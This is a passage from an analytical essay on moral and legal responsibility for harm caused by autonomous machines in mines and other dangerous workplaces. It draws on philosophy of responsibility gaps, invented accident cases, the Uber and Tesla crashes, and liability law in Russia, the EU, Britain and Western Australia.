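The manager did, however, decide to run the trucks. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) compare people in the manager's position with a driver who knows he has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He couldn't control the car during the seizure, but he had chosen to drive knowing what might happen. They conclude that a person can be responsible for harm without controlling events once they are under way. It is enough that she helped to cause the harm, chose freely and knew, or should have known, what kind of accident might follow, even if she didn't know when or where.

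According to Oimann and Tollon's summary, Johannes Himmelreich argues that a commander may have no control over a particular harm but still control the risk of it.

Lauwaert and Oimann accept that there may be a responsibility gap when nobody could have foreseen the harm. Such cases are probably uncommon in dangerous workplaces, because the ways heavy machines kill people are well known.

A more serious problem with their argument is that knowingly taking a risk isn't always wrong. The driver with epilepsy is to blame because he took an unreasonable risk. A healthy, careful driver also knows that cars kill people, but few would blame her if she hit a child who ran out in front of her.

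At the hypothetical site with 100 workers, automation halved the expected deaths. The manager who approved it knew that somebody would probably still die eventually. If she also took every reasonable precaution, it is hard to see what she did wrong. She still owes an explanation to the family of anyone who dies, so she is accountable, but she doesn't deserve blame. The reply therefore identifies someone to blame when a manager was careless, but not when everyone was careful.

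### More than one gap

Blame is only part of what people want after an accident. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, separate four problems:

- **Culpability:** nobody can fairly be blamed for the harm.
- **Moral accountability:** people can't explain to one another why something happened, as when a doctor can't tell a patient the reasons for a computer's diagnosis.
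- **Public accountability:** citizens can't get an explanation from a public body, perhaps because a private contractor wrote its software and keeps the details secret.
- **Active responsibility:** the people who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out.

Organisations can do a lot about the last three. A water company can require its supplier to disclose how a dosing model was trained, keep records that investigators can read, and give its engineers time to look for hazards. None of this guarantees that someone will be to blame when the model fails.

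Calling the fourth problem a gap is a little misleading, since someone is still responsible. A manager who ignores her duty to prevent harm can be blamed for ignoring it. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) goes further and argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be replaced by two narrower ones.

Other philosophers accept the gap in culpability and think it does little harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone involved took proper care. People accept this as long as the risk is as low as technology allows, both in total and for each person exposed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers know what proper care means for a bridge, but its meaning for AI is still disputed. A safety case helps because it records before the accident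 what the company considered sufficient, so investigators can judge that decision without relying on hindsight.

### Taking responsibility, or doing without it

A person can also take responsibility for harm that wasn't her fault. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, gives the example of a child who pours hot gravy over a cousin at a family dinner. The parents are expected to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger might, they would seem not to understand what being a parent involves. Goetze argues that computing professionals have a similar tie to the systems they design and must answer for harm those systems cause, even when they aren't blameworthy. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby defend a similar idea for medical AI whose reasoning nobody can inspect, in which those involved voluntarily take on some of the responsibility.

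This would give the injured person somebody to turn to. But the comparison with parents is weaker for a large company, where hundreds of programmers may have worked on a system and some may have left years ago. Programmers also have less say over a system than a parent has over a child. An engineer who can't stop a launch shouldn't be held solely responsible for it.

The company would do better to name someone before the machine starts work, and to give that person the power to shut it down and the money to remedy any harm it causes. Someone who accepts the job on those terms can't later complain that the responsibility was a surprise. The danger is that the company will appoint someone without giving them the power to stop the machine.

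Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, suggests that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some moral choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and making them is a heavy burden. Suppose two crews are trapped in a flooding mine and there is only one pump. If a machine sends the pump to one crew, no dispatcher has to live with having left the other to drown.

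Having a machine rank the crews would be a kindness to the dispatcher, but somebody would still have to decide how it ranks them. A committee with months to think may well choose better than a frightened dispatcher with two minutes. The committee should then defend its rule in public, and if it does, there is no responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also worry that people who can legitimately escape blame have less reason to prevent harm.

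Lauwaert and Oimann doubt that society always needs someone to blame. Engineers can often prevent a repeat by correcting the software, and a funeral can honour the victim without anyone being punished. This argument is right about prevention but less convincing about respect, because a family may want to hear someone admit that the death was wrong, which a funeral can't provide.

### The nearest person

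People who want someone to blame may blame whoever was closest. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this danger after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame when a larger system fails, even though she had little control over it. Elish writes, in a passage quoted by EPIC, that this protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator". The Observer column *Moral crumple zones* applies the idea to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, to Air France pilots and to the safety driver in Uber's test car.

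How people think about machines may be part of the cause. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) argues that people see an AI as only carrying out its assigned role, and therefore put more of the responsibility on its human teammate. However, *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites evidence that laypeople spread responsibility across the people and machines involved. Both could be true if people assign some responsibility to the machines but more to the humans.

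The safety driver in the Tempe crash deserves some blame, because she was watching her phone and could probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. But Uber had made her the main safeguard and seldom checked on its drivers. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while no court examined Uber's role. It was unfair that she bore Uber's share of the blame as well as her own.

The trainee's job at Wilpinjong required looking away from some of the bulldozers. If anyone had blamed the trainee for the collision, this would have been a clearer example.

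Keeping a human in the loop so that somebody will be responsible doesn't work if that person can't realistically catch the machine's errors. She is then responsible only on paper, and could be blamed for errors that aren't her fault.

Oimann and Tollon trace much of the wider dispute to a disagreement about what responsibility is. Matthias and Sparrow treat it as a fact about the person, such as whether she had control, so people can be right or wrong to blame her. Others, including Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh, start from how people hold one another responsible and think these practices can adapt to new machines. That makes a permanent responsibility gap unlikely, but it also seems to imply that the public could make an operator responsible just by blaming her. Defenders answer that the blame must also be fitting. They then have to explain what makes it fitting, and control and knowledge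 are the natural candidates.

### Mapping who was responsible

A group of engineers, philosophers and lawyers, mostly at the University of York, has developed a more practical approach. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, distinguish four ways of being responsible:

- **Causal responsibility:** someone's action or failure to act helped to bring about the harm.
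- **Role responsibility:** someone had a task or duty that came with their position.
- **Legal responsibility:** someone is liable to punishment or has to pay compensation.
- **Moral responsibility:** someone caused the harm voluntarily and could have foreseen it. To deserve blame, they must also have fallen short of a moral duty or a standard others could reasonably expect of them.

A person isn't blameworthy just because they caused harm or had a duty to prevent it. Porter and colleagues add that a duty is fair only if it is clear, suits the situation, can be carried out in practice and doesn't conflict with the person's other duties.

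In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) draw a map that links people, companies and machines to their tasks. They then go through the tasks with prompt words, much as engineers do in a hazard study, to check whether any task is missing, late, badly done, given to the wrong person or given to someone with too much to do.

In an invented example, a waste-sorting plant has twelve conveyor belts that often jam, and fitters climb onto them to clear blockages. Before a belt restarts, a machine-learning model checks camera images for anyone on it, and a remote supervisor then approves the restart. One afternoon a fitter in dusty grey overalls is lying on a belt. The system reports that the belt is clear, the supervisor approves the restart after four seconds, and the belt crushes the fitter's arm.

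Five parties played a part:

- The developer trained the model mostly on pictures of people in bright vests. It warned buyers in writing that it hadn't tested the model in heavy dust.
- The integrator, the firm that installed the system, put the camera in the dustiest part of the hall and didn't pass on the warning.
- The operator, the company that runs the plant, used to make fitters lock off a belt's power before climbing on. It dropped the rule because locking took too long.
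- The supervisor approved the restart on the basis of a blurred picture.
- The regulator accepted the new procedure without asking what would replace the lock.

Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the harm. All five pass this test. For instance, if the power had been locked off, the belt wouldn't have moved, whatever the camera system reported. Since the test rules nobody out, the next step in the map is to look at duties.

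The supervisor's duty was to check that the belt was clear before each restart. Each of the twelve belts jams about 40 times in a twelve-hour shift, which makes about 480 restarts. A proper check, with a second camera and a radio call to the fitter, takes two minutes. The checks alone would take about 16 hours, so nobody could have done the job as written.

| | Duty | Moral judgement | Question left for the law |
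|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Test the model and disclose its limits | Little blame if the warning was clear | Was the warning adequate? |
| **Integrator** | Fit the system to the site | Serious blame, since it knew about the dust problem | Did it breach its contract or a duty of care? |
| **Operator** | Keep workers safe | Most of the blame, since the danger was obvious | Did it break safety law? |
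| **Supervisor** | Check the belt before each restart | Little blame, since the duty was impossible | Was four seconds negligent? |
| **Regulator** | Review the plant's safeguards | Depends on what the company disclosed | Can anyone bring a claim against it? |

Several people are still to blame, even though the machine made the crucial error. The supervisor might deserve more of the blame if he had noticed that the pictures were useless and told nobody.

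The method is most useful before an accident. A team working through the prompt words would find that the supervisor had too much to do and that nobody had the task of testing the camera in the plant's dust, and fixing either problem could have saved the fitter's arm.

Now suppose that the company had kept the lock, tested the camera in dust and given the supervisor enough time. The fitter tells the supervisor he is clear of the belt, then climbs back on to fetch a tool. Just after that, his radio fails. The model misses him in a way no test had revealed, and in the same minute a hidden crack breaks the lock. If going back for the tool was allowed, everyone may have done their duty, in which case nobody deserves blame. This is a real responsibility gap, but it required the lock to break as well as the learned model to fail.

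The people who draw a map of an accident still have to make the moral judgements themselves. In their map of the Tempe crash, Ryan and colleagues hold Uber morally responsible for its poor safety culture, but they treat its weak risk analysis only as a cause. They reason that the analysis was possibly not voluntary, because of pressure to deliver and because staff were discouraged from raising safety concerns. That may excuse an engineer who feared for her job, but it is a poor excuse for the company, whose managers were best placed to relieve the pressure. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that such judgements may be highly subjective, so a company shouldn't be the only one to map its own accident.

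### Blaming the machine

If no person deserves the blame, the machine may not deserve it either. Goetze discusses Thomas Hellström's suggestion that some learning systems respond to something like praise and blame, because a penalty in training makes them less likely to repeat an action. Goetze answers that penalizing the machine may make it safer, but is closer to retraining a badly raised dog than to holding the machine responsible.

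Lauwaert and Oimann think that blame makes sense only if it can affect its target, physically or mentally, and that it can't affect today's machines. They don't rule out that it could affect future ones. If a surgeon replaced someone's nerve cells one by one with chips that did exactly the same job, it would be rash to insist that the person could no longer feel pain. Even a machine that could suffer wouldn't automatically be morally responsible, since dogs feel pain and nobody holds them morally responsible for breaking a vase.

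*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) makes a more practical case for making machines answerable. It points out that an AI agent may do serious harm when nobody can find its owner, and recommends ways for the state and injured people to hold the agent itself, or an associated entity, accountable. These measures could help with software that moves around the internet, but they add little in a mine or chemical plant, where everyone knows who owns the machine.

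Porter and colleagues object that talk of transferring responsibility to AI can help people avoid their own. If the camera were blamed, the owner of the sorting plant could switch it off, claim to have fixed the problem, and still leave the power unlocked. This is a good reason to reject machine responsibility for now, even for someone who isn't sure what machines might one day feel.

People are not necessarily responsible for everything machines do, though *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) comes close to saying that they are. It calls the responsibility gap a "mirage" because AI can bear no responsibility, and concludes that responsibility is concentrated on designers, deployers and operators. But lightning can't bear responsibility either, and sometimes nobody is to blame when it strikes. Whether a person is to blame depends on what she did and could have foreseen.

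### Where the gap comes from

Taking people out of danger can weaken responsibility even when the machine does not learn. Matthias describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth. Signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost. An operator in Perth who controls a rock-breaker in the Pilbara has no such delay, so if the picture and the link are good, she is about as responsible for its movements as she would be on site.

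Taking people out of the decision changes more. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018) observe in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems* that any delegation opens some gap, even when the delegate is human, because the delegate may not do what was wanted. With fixed rules, however, people still make the choices, but they make them earlier, when they write the rules and set the limits. Machine learning widens the gap because the system may acquire abilities its engineers didn't plan, and they may not understand how it reaches its decisions.

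Large organisations can have the same problem without any AI. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, nearly 200 people died. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design had several weaknesses. Philosophers call the difficulty of assigning responsibility in such cases the *problem of many hands*. Lauwaert and Oimann deny that it is a responsibility gap, because several people were to blame and the difficulty is how to divide the blame between them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that organisations can also create true gaps, where each person has a good excuse.

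If ten engineers each accept a small shortcut that is harmless alone, perhaps none of them deserves blame for the disaster the shortcuts cause together. But it was usually somebody's job to check the system as a whole, and if it was nobody's job, senior managers can be blamed for not assigning it.

Imagining the same accident with a fixed rule in place of the learned model can reveal the source of an apparent gap in responsibility. At the sorting plant, a simple light beam blocked by dirt could have given the same false all-clear, and the questions about the lock, the warning and the supervisor's workload would be unchanged. Most apparent gaps in dangerous workplaces probably arise this way, because many people are involved and their duties are badly assigned, and a company can close them before it starts the machine. Machine learning adds a smaller gap that is harder to close, consisting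 of errors that nobody taking reasonable care could have foreseen. This gap is likely to be larger on a city street than in a fenced mine, because engineers can anticipate less of what a machine will meet on the street.

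## Who pays and who is punished under the law

Civil law determines who compensates an injured person or a bereaved family, and criminal law determines whom the state punishes. A court can order a company to pay for a death even if nobody deserves moral blame for it. Because civil and criminal law apply different tests, a company can also owe a large sum for an accident that leads to no convictions, and an operator can be convicted without the employer ever appearing in court.

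### What each claim has to show

Suppose a driverless truck's brakes fail and it injures a surveyor at a mine. Five kinds of law may apply.

| Route | Who answers | What the other side must prove | Usual defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Negligence** | Anyone who owed the surveyor care | Carelessness that caused the injury | "We took reasonable care" |
| **Strict liability for dangerous things** | Whoever runs the truck | That the truck caused the injury | A narrow exception, such as a natural disaster |
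| **Product liability** | The maker of the truck or a part | A defect that caused the injury | "Nobody could have discovered the defect" |
| **Workplace safety duties** | The employer, and often suppliers and senior managers | A missing precaution | "It wasn't reasonably practicable" |
| **Criminal law** | Individuals, and in some countries companies | Every element of the crime, beyond reasonable doubt | Any reasonable doubt |

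Negligence law makes a person pay for harm that he could have prevented at reasonable expense but didn't. It is hard for the surveyor to find out what happened inside a company and a machine that he can't inspect.

Under strict liability for dangerous things, a surveyor injured by an automated truck can claim compensation without proving that anyone was at fault. The case for making the company that runs the trucks pay is that it decides how fast they go and who may walk near them, keeps the profit, and can insure the whole fleet, whereas the surveyor can do little except stay alert. The case for making the manufacturer pay is similar. Only the manufacturer can correct a design fault in every truck at once, and it can spread the cost of insurance over everything it sells.

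Under workplace safety law, an inspector can order a change or start a prosecution before anyone gets hurt. A fine doesn't compensate an injured worker, but criminal penalties are meant to influence managers who might otherwise treat compensation as a running cost that the insurer covers. The gravest offences usually require at least serious carelessness, because it would be unjust to imprison someone for an accident that nobody could have avoided.

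In many countries, the surveyor would first claim on compulsory work-injury insurance. It pays without proof of fault, but often less than a court would award.

### Russia: whoever runs the dangerous thing

Article 1079 of Russia's Civil Code makes companies and individuals pay for harm from a "source of increased danger", a category that includes vehicles, machinery and explosives. They do not have to pay if they prove that the harm was caused by force majeure (an extraordinary event that nobody could have avoided) or the victim's own intent. A court can also reduce the payment, for instance if the victim was grossly negligent.

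Under the exception in the second paragraph, an owner doesn't pay if it proves that others took the thing unlawfully, by theft or a similar act. Those who took it pay instead. If the owner was also at fault for losing possession of it, the court can make both pay.

"Owner" here means whoever lawfully uses the thing, including a company that rents it. The Russian Supreme Court's *Дело № 56-КГ24-16-К9* (2025) concerned a man who damaged a Lexus while driving a car registered to his wife. Lower courts ordered the wife to pay because of the registration. The Supreme Court overturned their rulings because married couples normally own a car jointly and either spouse can lawfully possess it. By the same reasoning, a mining company that leases driverless trucks would normally be liable for damage they cause, even though they are registered to another firm.

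Lawyers disagree about whether AI is itself a source of increased danger. The Supreme Court's 2010 guidance defines such a source as an activity that is more likely to cause harm because people can't fully control it. Zenin, Yapryntsev and Ivanova (2024), in *Category of "Legal Responsibility" in the Context of Its Application to Artificial Intelligence Systems*, argue that most AI, such as a voice assistant, poses no such danger. They add that strict liability can't encourage an owner to be careful if only the developer controls how the system behaves. The dispute matters little for a haul truck, which is a dangerous vehicle whether a person or software drives it. A mine also controls many of the conditions in which the truck operates, including its speed limit and where people work on foot.

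Kazantsev (2025), in *Правовые механизмы распределения ответственности* ("Legal Mechanisms for Distributing Liability"), argues that a learned model's error is not force majeure, even though nobody can fully predict it. Most motorists don't understand how their cars work either, but they can still influence what the cars do and are responsible for the results.

Russia's new AI law doesn't settle who is liable. The version that the State Duma passed on 8 July 2026 omits the liability provisions of an earlier draft, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), after a presidential council criticised parts of that draft for contradicting the Civil Code. www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reports that later by-laws are to cover responsibility for what neural networks produce. The law also applies only to general-purpose models with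 at least a billion parameters (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, 2026). A truck's obstacle detector does a single job, so it would fall outside the law however many parameters it had.

### The European Union: whoever made it

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product-liability rules from 1985. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December to 8 December.

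Under the directive, software, including AI, now counts as a product unless it is free, open-source and supplied outside any business. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the law requires or as people are entitled to expect. In judging this, courts must consider cybersecurity requirements and the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, add that a maker who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should stay liable for the harm it causes. Makers therefore largely can't avoid paying compensation by arguing that learning machines are unpredictable, which is the starting point of Matthias's responsibility gap.

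An injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. It must also presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use; or
- technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

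The last of these was written with machine learning in mind. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI works, or even why its workings make the case hard to prove. The company can rebut each presumption.

Trucks sold before the start date stay under the 1985 rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring a truck under the new rules. Converting an ordinary haul truck to drive itself would probably do so, but a small security fix probably wouldn't. A firm that converted a truck without the maker's consent would then be liable as the manufacturer.

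National parliaments have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many are late. By August only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reports that Germany's Bundestag passed its law in October. In Austria the government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, Januschewsky (2026) writes in *Neue Produkthaftung*. The delay can hurt victims, who generally can't rely on an unimplemented directive in a claim against a private company. An Austrian family might have to use the old law or sue the state for being late.

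The directive covers makers, importers and some sellers, but generally not a company that only operates the machine. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume in some cases that a defendant's carelessness caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A family that wants to sue a careless mine operator therefore still depends on national law.

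### Britain: from the driver's seat to a company

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers a narrower case, a person sitting behind the wheel of a car that is driving itself. Its scheme covers a car only after the government has authorised the car as self-driving and a company has accepted responsibility for how it drives. The Act calls this company the authorised self-driving entity.

While the system is driving, the person in the seat can't be prosecuted for how the car drives, for example if it jumps a red light. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance, and the law treats them as an ordinary driver again if they ignore a proper request to take over. A regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the problem or withdraw its authorisation, but the driver's offences don't automatically pass to the company. Hiding safety information from the regulator is a crime.

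Under an Act of 2018, the car's insurer compensates the victim, who doesn't have to wait for a dispute over fault to be settled. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. It can also recover money from a policyholder who didn't install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety.

The government has aimed to have the whole scheme running in the second half of 2027. It applies to vehicles on roads, so it wouldn't cover haul trucks in a closed quarry.

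### Two American crashes

After an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe in 2018, only the safety driver faced criminal charges. A prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. In 2020 a grand jury charged the driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled privately with the woman's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash.

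The settlement spared the family a long lawsuit. But because of the settlement and the safety driver's guilty plea, no court ruled on Uber's duties, and the driver was left in a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the failure of a system the driver only partly controlled.

A jury considered Tesla's liability in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. When he bent down to pick up his phone, the car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

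In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It set Tesla's share of the compensation at about $43 million and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla appealed, and on 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese report based on the American site Electrek. If the limit applies to Tesla's own share, the punitive damages would fall to about $129 million and the total to about $172 million.

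Because the jury assigned Tesla a third of the blame, Tesla owed only a third of the compensation. Under the new EU directive, the maker of a defective car can owe the injured person the full amount, even if another person also helped cause the harm. The maker could then try to recover part of the money from the driver. The EU rule protects victims better when the other person at fault can't pay, or is an intruder whom nobody can find.

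### An invented case: the false position

A mine's control system tracks its driverless trucks and keeps them away from people. In March the truck maker discovers a flaw that lets an intruder on the network falsify a truck's position, and sends out a security update. Installing it would stop the fleet for a shift, so the mine postpones it for eight weeks. In April an intruder uses the flaw to make the control system place one truck 60 metres from its true position, and the truck drives into an area where a fitter is repairing a grader. The truck's laser sensor detects him too late, and he dies. The police never identify the intruder.

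| | Russia | EU (mine in Germany) | Western Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pays the family first** | State accident insurance | Statutory accident insurance | The employer's compulsory insurance |
| **May owe more** | The mine, without proof of fault | The truck maker, without proof of fault | The mine or the maker, if negligent |
| **May face prosecution** | The intruder and managers | The intruder and managers | The intruder, the mine, its senior officers and the maker |
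| **Weakest point in the proof** | Whether the truck "left the mine's possession" | Whether the truck was defective | Whether the update would have prevented the death |

**Was the delay careless?** One way to judge is to compare the cost of a precaution, *B*, with the expected harm it would prevent. Going without it is careless if

*B* < *p* × *L*,

where *p* is the probability of the harm and *L* is the loss. Suppose a lost shift costs $40,000 and a court values the loss from a death at $10 million. The delay is then careless if the chance of a fatal attack during those eight weeks exceeds 0.4%, or one in 250. While only the maker knows about the flaw, the chance may be far lower. Once somebody publishes a working attack tool, it may be higher, and the same postponement becomes negligent overnight. The date on which the mine heard about the tool could therefore decide the case.

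The mine could also have taken the cheaper option of locking off nearby trucks whenever a crew was working on foot. If this would have cost $2,000 over the eight weeks, it would have been worthwhile at a risk of one in 5,000. A judge could accept the delay and still find the mine negligent for not locking off the trucks.

**In Russia**, the family can claim from the mine under Article 1079 for losses that the accident insurance doesn't cover, including their suffering. The mine would probably reply that a criminal had taken the truck out of its possession. But the mine's own system steered the truck, using a false position, so a court could well hold that the mine possessed it throughout. The mine would then have to pay, whether or not the delay was careless.

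If the court accepts that the truck had left the mine's possession, the mine is liable under this Article only if it was at fault. If it was, the court can order it to pay alongside the intruder. Otherwise, the family is left with a claim against an intruder nobody can find. Force majeure is a poor defence either way, because the mine had been sent a fix for the flaw.

A claim against the maker would be harder. The Civil Code's strict rules on defective goods cover only goods bought for consumer use, which excludes haul trucks. The family would have to rely on the general rule, under which they must prove that the maker wrongfully caused the death, and the maker must prove that it wasn't at fault to avoid liability.

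Prosecutors could charge the intruder with a computer crime and, depending on what he intended, with killing the fitter. They could also charge a manager who broke industrial safety rules, but not the company, because Russian law doesn't hold companies criminally liable.

**In Germany**, the accident insurer pays the family, who generally can't sue the employer unless it caused the death deliberately. They can instead sue the truck's maker if it sold the truck after 8 December 2026.

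The maker would point out that it had supplied the update. Under the recitals, a maker shouldn't be liable for a missing update if the owner failed to install one the maker supplied. This protects the maker only if the missing update is the defect. If the software was already flawed when the truck was sold, the family can argue that the truck was defective from the start. A better later version doesn't prove that, so they would need evidence that the original software wasn't safe enough, for example that it accepted position messages without checking who had sent them.

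If the maker is liable under the directive, neither the intruder's attack nor the mine's delay would reduce what it owes, because both are acts or omissions of third parties. Only fault by the fitter, or by someone he was responsible for, could reduce it. The maker might also argue that nobody could have discovered the flaw, but this would be difficult because it found the flaw itself a month before the death. Oddly, the maker may have to pay the family even though it wrote the fix, while the mine that ignored the fix may not. The accident insurer, however, may be able to claim back some of its own costs.

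German prosecutors could charge a manager with negligent killing, but not the mining company as such. France, by contrast, can prosecute companies too.

**In Western Australia**, the fitter's dependants receive a payment from the employer's insurance without having to prove fault. To get more from the mine, they would have to sue it for negligence. Australian consumer law makes manufacturers strictly liable for unsafe goods, but it excludes losses that workers' compensation can cover, so it would help the dependants little.

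The state would rely mainly on the *Work Health and Safety Act 2020*. The mine must do what is reasonably practicable to keep workers safe, and cost is an excuse only if it is grossly disproportionate to the risk. This test is stricter than simply comparing *B* with *p* × *L*. Prosecutors could also cite the state's code of practice for autonomous mines against the company. Companies that design or supply equipment have duties as well, so the maker could also be prosecuted.

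Industrial manslaughter carries up to 20 years in prison for an individual and a fine of A$10 million for a company. Prosecutors would have to prove that the mining company or a senior officer knew the conduct was likely to cause death or serious harm and disregarded the risk. They might be able to prove this with an email warning that the flaw could kill someone and a later order to keep the trucks running, but not with a maintenance calendar that lists the update in the wrong month.

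Causation could defeat the prosecution even if the delay was plainly careless. The intruder might also have had a stolen password that would have worked after the update. If experts are 70% sure that he needed the flaw to get in, a civil court in Australia can find that the delay caused the death, because the link has to be only more likely than not. A criminal court should acquit the defendant of any offence that depends on that link. Prosecutors could still pursue a lesser safety offence, for which it is enough that the delay exposed the fitter to a risk of death.

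### The records that decide the case

| Record | What it can show | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensor data** | Where the truck and the fitter really were | The truck's computer, and sometimes the maker |
| **Commands and network logs** | What the control system ordered and who sent the false position | The mine or its network supplier |
| **Software versions** | Whether the flaw was present and who postponed the fix | The maker and the mine |
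| **Alarms, radio calls, screen recordings and rosters** | Who could have intervened, and what they saw | The mine or its remote control centre |

Investigators need more than one record to establish who was at fault. The control system's log would show the truck in the wrong place, because the intruder had falsified its position. Investigators would discover this by comparing the log with the truck's laser data, which might show an earth bank 12 metres away when the map put it at 72. The clocks behind the logs also have to agree, because at 40 km/h a three-second difference shifts the truck's apparent position by 33 metres, enough to make a supervisor look careless when she had no time to act.

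Each of these records is held by a company that might have to pay. In *Benavides*, Tesla said for years that it didn't have important data from the crash. An expert for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer and found that the car had sent Tesla a copy. Tesla denied hiding it deliberately. In another Florida case, a family asked a court to end the lawsuit in its favour because, it said, Tesla had repeatedly refused to hand over impact test records, according to Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*.

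Good records can also show that a machine was not at fault. After a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, as Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports. Without a record of the driver's actions, a jury might have blamed the software.

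From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require machines to be able to keep a record of safety software versions for five years after each upload. Data about the safety decisions of software-based safety systems must be kept for only one year. But under the product-liability directive, an injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. A maker could lawfully delete the most useful evidence before a claimant's lawyer asks for it. If a machine can't log what the law requires, the court presumes a defect, but the directive's recitals don't extend this to a log that the company deleted on schedule. Within days of the accident, the claimant's lawyer should demand that the companies preserve the data.

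A mine can protect itself by sending a copy of each log to a separate computer where nobody, including its own staff, can change old entries. The copy also preserves the evidence if an intruder deletes his traces from the original. It should include routine entries, such as who chose to postpone an update and why, because a manager is in a far better position after a death if he recorded a sensible reason when he made the decision.

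### Does strict liability keep safer machines away?

Companies often object that strict liability discourages automation that would save lives. The three attorneys general made the related argument in *Benavides* that excessive punitive damages hold back useful innovation. Punitive damages are a separate matter, however, because they require especially bad conduct and strict liability does not.

The objection can be right when families must prove negligence if a human was driving but not if a machine was. At the invented site with 100 workers, automation cut expected deaths from 0.020 to 0.010 a year. Suppose a successful claim for a death costs the company $5 million, a quarter of negligence claims succeed, and every claim succeeds when negligence needn't be proved. Automation then raises the company's expected bill from $25,000 a year (0.020 × 0.25 × $5 million) to $50,000 (0.010 × $5 million),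 even though it halves expected deaths.

This happens because the law treats the two kinds of driver differently. If strict liability applied to both, automating would cut the company's liability from $100,000 to $50,000, which would give it a reason to automate. Article 1079 comes close to this because it covers a dangerous vehicle whether or not anyone is in the cab. No-fault insurance for workers also comes close. Making it harder to sue over machines would remove the distortion too, but the families would bear more of the loss.

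A maker may still worry that it pays for the accidents while the mine keeps the savings, but it can raise its prices. Even if the maker bore the whole $50,000 a year, that would be $2,500 for each truck in a fleet of 20, and a large haul truck costs millions. EU law also lets the maker escape liability if the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. EU countries may remove this defence in some circumstances, and Finland will continue to do without it, according to Reed Smith.

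Attacks on shared software are harder to insure against than mechanical failures. Brake failures happen at different mines in different years, so an insurer can predict the yearly total. An attack on a software flaw could kill people at every mine using that software on the same day, so an insurer may exclude such attacks or charge more than small companies can afford. Injuries from a cyberattack may also go uncovered, because cyber insurance often excludes injuries and ordinary liability insurance often excludes cyberattacks. Reed Smith advises companies to check all these policies against the new directive. Western Australia bars companies from insuring against safety fines, so that they have to pay the fines themselves.

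International agreements on nuclear accidents make the plant's operator strictly liable, require it to carry insurance, and allow a limit on what it must pay. Similar rules could make fleet-wide attacks insurable, though victims or taxpayers would bear any loss above the limit. The EU has ruled out such limits for ordinary products.

Kazantsev proposes dividing liability according to each party's actual influence on the AI system. That is fair between companies, but it could leave the fitter's widow waiting for years while the maker, the mine and the network supplier argue over their shares. Under the EU directive, if several companies are liable for the same damage, she can claim the full amount from any one of them, and that company can then try to recover the others' shares.
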